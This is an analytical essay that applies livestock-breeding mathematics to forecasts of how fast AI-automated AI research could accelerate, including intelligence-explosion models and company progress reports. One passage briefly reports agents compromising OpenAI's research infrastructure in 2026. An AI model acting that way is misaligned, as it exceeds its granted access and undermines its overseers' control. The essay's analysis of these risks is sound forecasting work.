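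There is some direct evidence that variety helps research agents. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined about 11,000 agent runs on the Kaggle contests of MLE-bench. They measured the variety of model types in each agent's first few plans and found that better agents tended to have more varied plans. This correlation could mean that stronger models are both more inventive and better at programming. They therefore changed the instructions of two agent systems so that each would propose less varied ideas, without changing the underlying model. The share of runs that won a medal fell by roughly 7 to 8 percentage points.

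Part of that benefit probably arises because an agent with several different plans is more likely to have one it can get working than an agent with five versions of the same plan, all of which may fail. This would matter less for agents that are better at programming, so the benefit may have shrunk since 2025.

Adding variety also tends to lower the value of the average proposal, because strange ideas are usually worse. In the earlier formula, the average kept edit is worth m + i × r × σ, where m is the value of the average proposal. With i at 2.29 and r at 0.5, raising σ by 0.1 is worthwhile only if m falls by less than about 0.11. A more accurate score raises r, so the same increase in σ would justify a larger fall in m.

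Training a model on its own successes can shrink σ in much the same way that selection does. Si and colleagues saw this when their model settled on a few simple ideas. Each round of mating restores half of a herd's original variation, but nothing comparable happens to a model after training unless its developers reward variety.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The proposals could also become less valuable because researchers have already made the easy improvements. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of several technologies with the research effort behind them. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

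Hill reports that new varieties raised US maize yields steadily, by about 1% for each year of introduction, over the 70 years from 1930. By Bloom and colleagues' narrower measure, research to improve maize seed grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. Breeders did not run out of variation, but they needed far more research to keep yields rising at the same rate.

The breeder's equation allows two very different readings of that result. If all the extra effort went into testing more candidates for one place, 2,000 instead of 100, i would rise from 2.51 to 3.43, or by 37%. Steady gains would then mean that r × σ had fallen by only about 27%, and most of the apparent decline would come from the poor returns to testing more candidates. If instead every good discovery adds to the others, as edits to a program do, twenty times the effort should have produced twenty times the gain, so steady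 gains would mean that the average discovery had become about twenty times less valuable. Maize research lies somewhere between these extremes. Some of it also goes into keeping up with new diseases, which doesn't show up as progress.

AI research on a fixed task looks more like the second case. Most of the largest steps in the NanoGPT speedrun came early, and Prime Intellect's agents needed about 10,000 runs to beat a human record by 2%.

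A change in the task can restore useful variation. A new dataset cut nanochat's record by more than twice as much as the 20 edits that an agent later found within the existing recipe. Larger models can also make an old idea more valuable, as happened when the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM network grew with model size. New chips can do the same for methods that were previously too slow.

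Breeders get fresh variation by crossing their stock with outside plants or animals, which usually lowers quality temporarily. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* suggests that for advanced maize programmes, the short-term benefit may not justify the cost of testing and adapting new material. A new type of AI model probably starts at the same disadvantage, because it is compared with a design that researchers have spent years tuning. An agent that judges every change by a five-minute test would usually reject the new model.

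Forecasters who expect rapid progress from software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, therefore need to explain where new variation will come from. Ideas from other fields would still be available, and better models may propose things that current ones don't. But hardware growth would no longer create new opportunities for the loop, and past estimates of σ come from decades when hardware kept growing.

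## How short can the AI research cycle become?

The cycle length (L) of an AI experiment is the time it takes to think of a change, code it, wait for chips to become available, run the experiment, analyse the result and decide whether to keep the change. Agents have taken over much of the coding but little of the deciding, and they do not shorten a five-day training run.

### What automation can remove

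The table divides an invented ten-day cycle into these stages. The last column is a rough judgement from the surveys and interviews described later.

| Stage | Days | What agents change so far |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | A little; people still set the direction |
| Coding | 2 | A great deal |
| Waiting for chips | 0.5 | Nothing, or they lengthen the queue by proposing more runs |
| Running | 5 | A little, by catching failed runs early |
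| Analysing | 1 | Part of the work |
| Deciding | 0.5 | A little |

If agents did all the coding instantly, the cycle would fall to eight days and the lab would complete 25% more cycles. If they removed every stage except the run, it would fall to five days, which at best doubles the pace. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

where f is the share of the cycle that stays fixed and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. With f at one half, making everything else ten times faster already gives a speed-up of 1.8. Even infinitely fast agents could add only another 0.2.

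A lab can fill the five days with other projects, and most do. That gives it more candidates, but an experiment that depends on the result of the last one still has to wait. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent testing one idea at a time on Kaggle tasks with heavy computation gets through about 1 to 20 candidates a day. Eight chips working in parallel test about eight times as many, but no single test finishes sooner. The researchers' system saves some waiting by starting a new attempt whenever a chip becomes free, instead of waiting for the slowest test in a batch.

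### Where the time goes

Few studies have measured how AI researchers spend their time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this takes little dedicated time. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those who trained large models found running experiments a serious challenge.

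Nobody in that study recorded hours, and its findings are now out of date because agents have since taken over most of the work that took longest in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that splits AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

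By then agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. People had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company's stock of chips had also grown a lot.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers from leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main remaining limit. One thought a past project would have gone only 50% faster, and another thought ten times faster. By the formula above, about two-thirds of the project's time was fixed in the first case and a tenth in the second.

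The formula overstates how much the researchers disagree about waiting, because some of them also expected perfect coders to need fewer runs. One estimated that removing bugs, including experiments that turn out to address the wrong question, would speed up the experimental part of a project two to five times. Another put the same benefit at 5%.

A newer survey covers people who have capable agents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they did tasks 3 times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR suspects that people spend some of the saved time on things that AI has made easy, such as an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. Fixed stages could also produce such a gap. The answers may be too high, since people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's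 effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also asked respondents how they divide their time between activities, but left those answers out of its analysis.

The most detailed description of a whole project is hypothetical. Kwa (2026) ran an exercise in which three METR researchers pretended to have agents that could do tasks that take humans 200 hours. Afterwards he sketched what a future METR project might look like. The project takes about 42 days, and agents work for about 8 hours of that time. The company whose model METR is testing spends 14 days reviewing the findings, getting access to an unreleased model takes 10 days, and METR's leaders spend 5 days on their main review.

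In that sketch, agents write the test software in 3 hours, a job that Kwa thinks would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. With two weeks added back, the project would take about 56 days, so removing nearly all of that coding makes it only a third faster. Making the remaining eight hours of agent work instantaneous would save less than 1%. METR depends on other companies for access and review, so a lab that studies its own models would probably wait less.

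Some of the waiting may be avoidable. Tom Cunningham, who took part in the exercise, suggests that agents could predict reviewers' comments and benchmark results, so that a researcher could improve a draft before sending it out. Kwa adds that labs could start long experiments before they know whether they need them. But Cunningham's idea depends on accurate predictions, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI models still predict experimental results fairly poorly.

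### How long should a run be?

A lab can also shorten the run itself, usually at some cost in accuracy (r). Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let t₀ be the overhead, meaning all the days in a cycle when the experiment isn't running, and let t be the length of the run. Suppose that

r = √(t / (t + 4))

which has the same form as the accuracy of a progeny test, with days of running in place of daughters. If the number of candidates per round and their useful variation (σ) stay the same, gain per day is proportional to r / (t₀ + t). Setting the derivative to zero gives t² + 2t = 2t₀, so the best run length is

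t = √(1 + 2t₀) − 1

With an overhead of 4 days the best run is 2 days. With half a day it is about 0.4 days, or ten hours.

| | Overhead 4 days, best run | Overhead 0.5 days, same run | Overhead 0.5 days, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 days | 2 days | 0.41 days |
| Whole cycle | 6 days | 2.5 days | 0.91 days |
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gain per day, relative | 1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Overhead has fallen eightfold, but gain per day rises only about 3.5 times. It would rise even less in a lab that automated its overhead but kept its old two-day runs.

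Shortening the run makes sense because, when overhead falls, each extra day of running lengthens the cycle by a larger percentage. When overhead is 4 days, a third day of running lengthens the cycle by 17% and raises accuracy by 13%, so it is almost worthwhile. When overhead is half a day, the same extra day lengthens the cycle by 40% for the same gain in accuracy. Accepting lower accuracy after automation can therefore be sensible, as it was for cattle breeders. A forecaster who used the new, shorter L but left r unchanged would predict a 6.6-fold increase here, almost twice the true one.

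This calculation measures gain relative to the average candidate, which suits a breeder better than a lab. If the typical edit instead makes the program worse by 0.5σ and the lab keeps the top 2.9%, as in an earlier example, the best run length is 3 days with the long overhead and about 1.2 days with the short one. Moving to the short overhead lowers accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.48 and raises gain per day by a factor of 2.5. A lab that chose ten-hour runs anyway would lose more than a third of the possible gain.

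There are other reasons not to shorten runs as far as the formula suggests. Cutting overhead by another factor of eight, to an hour and a half, would shorten the best run to about an hour and a half too, with an accuracy of 0.12. At that accuracy, if the typical edit does harm, the edits the lab keeps also do harm on average. The formula also accounts only for the noise in short runs, but they may consistently favour changes that help only early in training. Finally, the faster schedule keeps the chips busy 45% of the time instead of 33%, so a lab with no idle chips would have to take the extra chip time from other projects.

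According to the researchers Forethought interviewed, coding time usually limits small experiments, and people remove most of the bugs from large experiments by testing at small scale first. So agents should reduce overhead most for the experiments that were already short. That would make small runs even quicker relative to large ones, which makes it more valuable to know how well small runs predict large ones.

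### Actual durations

Published timings run from minutes to months. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) compares optimisers on a small language model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) puts many experiments into one training run, so a single long wait produces several results. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports in unusual detail how long it took to train a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took about five times as long as post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason.

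| Stage | Duration | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One autoresearch test | 5 minutes | |
| One run in the optimiser comparison | about 9.5 hours | 8 |
| One run containing many experiments, 1 billion parameters | 15 days | 8 |
| *Olmo 3*, pretraining | about 47 days | 512, then 1,024 |
| *Olmo 3*, post-training | about 9 days | up to 1,024 |
| *Olmo 3*, extra reinforcement learning after release | 21 days | 224 |

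The nine days of post-training include several attempts at each stage with different settings. The 56-day total excludes the earlier research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that a company first runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases.

The public often doesn't hear of a model until weeks or months after its training ends, according to Epoch AI. Safety testing and preparing the model for customers presumably take up some of that time, but the figure doesn't separate them. The delay matters less for research than it seems to, because a company's own researchers can start using a model before anyone outside does.

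### Waits that money can shorten

Holstein breeders can't buy their way past the biological minimum for a generation. The long waits in AI research are different in kind. A training run takes

run time = compute needed / (number of chips × compute per chip per day)

and a company can change every term. The main part of *Olmo 3*'s pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024. With 2,048 chips throughout, and no loss of efficiency, the same work would have taken about 20 days instead of 44.5.

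Companies have so far used their chips mostly to make models bigger. Epoch AI finds that training time for the leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Training is the longest stage of the research cycle, and it has been getting longer while agents shortened the other stages. Cattle breeders did the opposite by shortening their longest stage.

Competition limits how long a training run is worth making. A company that starts a very long run is stuck with today's methods, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Let g be the annual growth rate of training efficiency and d the length in years of a run that must end on a given date. The run's effective size is proportional to d × e^(−g × d), because a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods. Effective size is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become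 3 times as efficient each year and that chips become 1.35 times as powerful for the same money, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months. On current trends, training runs for the leading models will reach that length around 2027, with an estimated range of 2025 to 2029.

The limit falls as progress speeds up. If algorithmic efficiency grew ten times faster, 1/g would be about a month. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly argues that companies in a period of very fast progress would finish runs early so that their models were not out of date by the time they were released. In its example, better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, and a company could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model.

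This is a good argument that training time would delay very rapid progress but not prevent it. However, it depends on companies giving up some size for speed, and until now they have done the reverse. It also depends on efficiency gains arriving first, and those gains come from the same research cycle that the long runs are slowing down. Forethought accepts that shorter and shorter runs might not sustain progress.

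Some waits exist for safety, and a company could remove them but shouldn't always do so. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down its training service, restored it with new restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on its Astra models again, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% the following week. Other models took up about 85% of that drop. So the restrictions held back the newest model much more than they held back experiments in general.

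### Five-minute tests and two-month generations

Agents that test an edit every five minutes do not produce a better agent every five minutes. The edits they find in the inner loop improve the agents only once the outer loop has trained a new model. The breeders' formula for unequal paths applies here, at least as an analogy:

gain per year = (gain in inner loop + gain in outer loop) / (time in inner loop + time in outer loop)

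The two loops belong in one sum because neither can replace the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents spend 30 days searching for edits and the company then spends 90 days training and testing the new model. The search adds 1 unit of gain, and the training and testing stage adds another because the company tries several versions at full size and picks the best. The total is 2 units every 120 days. If agents could find the same edits in five minutes, the full cycle would still take 90 days, so the pace would rise by only a third. Halving the cycle for cocks alone had a similarly modest effect in the hen simulations.

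Faster tests are more useful if the agents keep searching for the full 30 days. If they found three times as much improvement, the gain would be 4 units every 120 days, twice the original pace. This option suits a lab because the edits it keeps add up. Each generation would be better but would take just as long to arrive. The option also works only while the agents still have good ideas and small tests still predict how large models will perform.

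A company can also shorten the outer loop by improving the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, without any training, or by repeating only the post-training. On *Olmo 3*'s timings, repeating only the post-training would take 9 days instead of 56, so a company could do it about six times as often. But the more a company relies on this, the more it depends on what the pretrained model can already do. Nobody knows how much successive rounds of post-training could improve a model before the company needed to pretrain a new one.

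This makes it hard to estimate L from model release dates. 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, dates Google's first Gemini 4 model to 30 September and the fourth to 18 November, an average gap of about 16 days. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called AI help in developing new models a major factor in the lab's progress. Even if he is right, the generation interval need not be 16 days, just as a herd in which a calf is born every week doesn't have a generation interval of one week. Google could have trained the four models side by side, or made several of them from one pretrained model. The generation interval would be the time from when one model starts helping with research to when a model it helped to build takes over that work.

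## What changes when the AI being improved also does the research?

A better AI model may also be a better AI researcher, so each round of selection can change how well the next one goes. Breeding has no equivalent. Geneticists and statisticians have greatly improved breeders' methods, but a cow that gives more milk doesn't help them choose the next bull. Breeding records therefore can't show how much difference this feedback makes.

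Let A stand for a model's capability at AI research. The breeder's equation becomes

gain per year = i(A) × r(A) × σ(A) / L(A)

where every term now depends on A. A more capable model can code and test more candidates, which raises selection intensity (i). It can design small experiments that better predict full-scale results, which raises accuracy (r), and it can finish a round sooner, which shortens the cycle (L). Its effect on useful variation (σ) could go either way. It may have better ideas, but it also starts from a better program, in which researchers have already made the easy improvements.

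In this example with invented numbers, the first round takes 12 months and adds 1 unit of capability. Each round raises i by 2%, r by 3% and σ by 5%, so the gain per round grows by about 10%. Each round also makes the next one 20% shorter. The table gives the total gain from completed rounds.

| Years | Nothing changes, as in breeding | Only the gain per round grows | Rounds also shorten, to a minimum of 3 months | Rounds shorten without limit |
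|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.1 | 18.5 | Infinite |
| 7 | 7 | 9.5 | 51 | – |

In the last column, each round takes 80% as long as the one before (12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on). The rounds never add up to more than 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so infinitely many would fit into five years. That is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then. With a 3-month minimum per round, the total gain stays finite, but after seven years it is still seven times what a breeder would get.

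Some of the other improvements would run out too. If r began at 0.5, it would reach 0.85 by the 19th round, and it can't pass 1. Under a bell curve, i rises more and more slowly as the number of candidates grows. Lasting feedback would therefore have to come mainly from σ, or from keeping more changes whose effects add up.

### Where runaway growth comes from

Most forecasters don't model these terms separately. They use one equation for the pace of progress:

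dA/dt = k × A^q

Each time A doubles, the pace rises by a factor of 2^q, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−q) times as long as the one before. If q is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If q is 0.5, each takes 41% longer than the last. If q is 1.5, each takes 29% less time, and if the first took a year, all the later doublings would finish within about three and a half years of the start. On a graph, A would climb towards a vertical line (an asymptote) at that date.

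The usual way to estimate q comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With L* for research labour,

dA/dt = δ × L*^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many people working at once usually make less than twice the progress. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as A rises. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, q is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows in percentage terms.

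Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, K, and let A measure how efficiently the software uses it. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so L* = K × A. Substituting that in gives

dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and so q = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and leaves out any rise in intelligence.

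Breeding mathematics suggests that λ could vary widely. If a team can use only the best of its candidates, going from 100 to 200 candidates raises the selection intensity i from 2.51 to 2.75, which corresponds to a λ of only about 0.13. If the gains from every good change add up, doubling the candidates doubles the total gain and λ is 1. The chance of runaway growth therefore depends heavily on whether AI researchers' discoveries can be combined or only the best one can be used.

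### Estimates of the feedback

Forethought's Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first 2 papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. In one version, the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, so the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months and progress fizzles out. In the other, the next two need only 3 and 4.5 papers. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into 8 months. Ideas become harder to find in both versions, but growth runs away only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

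The same threshold can be written as a ratio, with runaway growth requiring λ/β to exceed 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Many papers call it r, but it is unrelated to a breeder's accuracy.) Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. They raise their best guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures miss some kinds of improvement, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing.

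Progress could still be fast with a ratio below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the ratio were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns this into a forecast. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally good AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, compute stays constant and people never pause the process. The simulation draws its main inputs at random from these ranges:

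| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Ratio of returns, λ/β, adjusted for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for software to improve, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

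Feedback has surprisingly little effect on the one-year figures. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. The immediate speed-up exceeds 6 in 60% of the random draws and exceeds the 20 needed for ten years of progress in 17%. The simulation's results are almost the same, 57% and 18%, even though the simulation lets the pace change after the first day and this calculation does not. Some simulation runs accelerate while others slow down or reach the limits of software, and over a year these effects seem to cancel out.

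Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Davidson and Houlden find a 41% chance that some four-month period contains three years of progress, compared with 21% at a constant pace. But at their median values, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the one before. The typical forecast is therefore closer to what happened in dairy cattle, where a large change raised the rate of progress once, than to runaway growth.

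The median ratio of 1.2 is also fragile. Davidson and Houlden start from the ratio of 1.4 for computer vision and double it because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper. They then raise it for improvements made after pretraining and lower it to account for fixed experimental compute, a fixed scale of hardware, and returns that worsen over time. The evidence for the doubling comes from toy experiments and studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the median would be 0.6.

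Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect stronger feedback. They average estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so q is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and nothing else slowed the process, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

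A λ of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. In Jones's model, λ is no higher than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth runs away, but λ also has a large effect on how soon anyone would notice. Lowering λ to 0.6 while keeping the ratio the same reduces q to about 1.17. Progress would then take about three years to become ten times as fast, and software would have to improve nearly a million-fold on the way, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation.

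Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close today's AI companies are to the threshold at which progress accelerates without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. To reach the threshold, those 4.5 points would have to at least double the productivity of AI research, which requires a gain of at least roughly 15% per point. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. At 9%, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research productivity by only about 50%.

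Acceleration could also start and then stop if AI researchers can improve only part of the training process. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they cut that process's compute to zero, the total only halves. Breeders faced the same limit when young bulls still had to mate with older cows.

### Progress in rounds

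In the growth equation, any gain in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, an improvement helps only after somebody has built it into a model or tool that does research. Ord therefore models progress in separate rounds and tracks how much each round adds and how long it takes. He calls the length of a round the generation time, as breeders do.

Let round n take a time Lₙ and add Gₙ to capability. Ord proves that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if

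- L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. If the cycle times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and A passes every level before then.

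These examples show that very large gains can't make up for cycle times that shrink too slowly. All lengths are in years.

| Length of round n | What the round does to A | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds A² | No |
| 1/n | Multiplies it by 2^A | No |
| 1/2ⁿ | Adds 1 | Yes, after 1 year |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n | Yes, after about 100 years |

If cycles shrink as 1/n, their total length, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit, so there is no asymptote at a finite date. In the continuous equation, growth at a rate of A² (q = 2) produces an asymptote. Adding A² once a year instead gives extremely fast growth but no asymptote. An asymptote therefore depends mainly on the cycle length L, while i, r and σ only have to stay high enough for the gains to keep adding up.

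An asymptote is also a poor guide to how dramatic progress would be. If A starts at 1, then after just over two years it has more than 600 digits in the second example but is still below 4 in the last.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that would meet both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Real chips need factories and growing amounts of research, so this couldn't continue for long.

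Ord thinks it very unlikely that research cycles can shrink towards zero. An agent can already rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that loop to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing new chip-making machinery can take decades.

He sketches what might happen if L has a floor. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over, the cycle shortens and the growth rate climbs. Once L reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, if each round still improves A by the same percentage. Eventually A levels off near some limit. In the invented example at the start, the yearly gain keeps growing by 46% a year once every round takes 3 months.

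A lower limit on the generation interval L doesn't rule out Forethought's forecast. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, has recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a factor of 1,000. If a generation took at least two months, at most six would fit into a year. To make three years of progress in that year, each generation would have to improve effective compute by a factor of about 3.2, which is demanding but imaginable. Ten years of progress in one year would require a factor of about 46 per generation.

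Davidson and Houlden tested whether retraining would slow progress, assuming that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly changed. But that assumption lets training become as short as necessary, so the test doesn't show what would happen if training time had a fixed minimum.

Ord's result also makes early warning harder. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. It would grow about 300-fold in the first year but never reach an asymptote, even though under the simple equation a rising growth rate means that q is above 1 and an asymptote lies ahead. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future path, so a few months of data can't show whether one is coming. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and the reinforcement learning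 that follows it.

The choice of scale also affects q. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Taking a logarithm doesn't remove a vertical asymptote, but other changes of scale can. If A is the average time between mistakes, it becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes on the tasks in the test, while the error rate just falls to zero.

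Ord thinks it would be dangerous even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and he thinks AI capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research, companies' deliberation or society's ability to respond.

### Weak data and an overstretched model

Chan and colleagues average estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who trust those estimates much less. Ho and Whitfill used publications in each field to measure research effort, which leaves out ideas from other fields. Today's language models, for example, use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. When they used OpenAI's staff and compute instead, they missed the academic research that OpenAI builds on. They had only an average rate of software improvement, so they assumed the rate was constant. Their central estimates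 of λ/β run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of the three fields extend well below 1.

Growing compute may also have inflated the estimates. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute supplies about two-thirds of the input to research and stops growing, all their estimates fall to a third of their size, between 0.4 and 0.6. This is another form of the dispute about compute, and it could change the answer by itself.

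They also doubt that Jones's model applies. He designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but forecasters apply it to AI workforces that might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The model doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so in the model, infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The model has no L, and this omission matters much more when labour grows a thousandfold than when it grows by 3%.

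Ho and Whitfill find an explosion plausible on the existing evidence and think we would now learn more from experiments than from further modelling. Chan and colleagues accept many of the same doubts but also give reasons to think an explosion is more likely. For example, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, making a model smarter is worth more than the equations imply.

### Lambert's practical brakes

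Nathan Lambert, who has worked on training open language models, bases his argument on how AI companies operate. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), published on his blog Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects so much loss along the way that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

His first objection is that agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In his experience, over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at other things. An earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), describes a case from a project called Tülu 3, in which a small set of artificial examples for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved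 its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. In the breeder's terms, r may be high for the number an agent optimises but low for the quality of the finished model, and faster cycles would not help with that.

Lambert's second objection is that each additional agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, and some gain more from 30 or 40, but he doubts that many people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so useful variation grows much more slowly than the number of agents, which fits the evidence on repetitive research ideas. His doubt about people finding enough tasks looks weaker than it did in early 2026. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI did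 on its own, with people giving only broad direction, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

The third objection is that people will keep control of the budget. Companies have little compute to spare, and their leaders argue over who gets it. Lambert thinks those leaders are unlikely to let automated researchers use billions of dollars' worth of compute without supervision. He doesn't think this alone would cause much friction, but every decision that waits for a person adds to L. Davidson and Houlden leave such waits out of their forecast, along with any pause to check that a new model is safe or legal. Their 60% is therefore the chance of three years' progress in one year if a company lets the process run without stopping.

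## Do the records of AI progress show the predicted speed-up?

Between October and December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released evidence on how fast their models were improving. Google found no significant speed-up. An outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's data showed one measure improving seven times as fast.

All three measured gain per year, the left-hand side of the breeder's equation, so none of them shows which term changed. Gains can speed up without better research. Cows give more milk when farmers feed them better, and models score higher when companies train them with more compute. The University of Minnesota could separate the effect of breeding from that of feeding because it kept an unselected herd in the same barns. The AI equivalent would be to train a model with last year's recipe and this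 year's compute, but no company appears to have published such a comparison.

### Google: more AI code, same pace

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

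According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to change the shared code) were fully autonomous, meaning the agent needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agent several times or rewrote important parts.

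A simple explanation based on the equation is that agents shortened the coding part of the cycle, while people took as long as usual over the rest. The 88% is only loosely related to cycle length (L), though, because an agent fails the autonomy test whether it needs four quick replies or a person spends a week rewriting its work.

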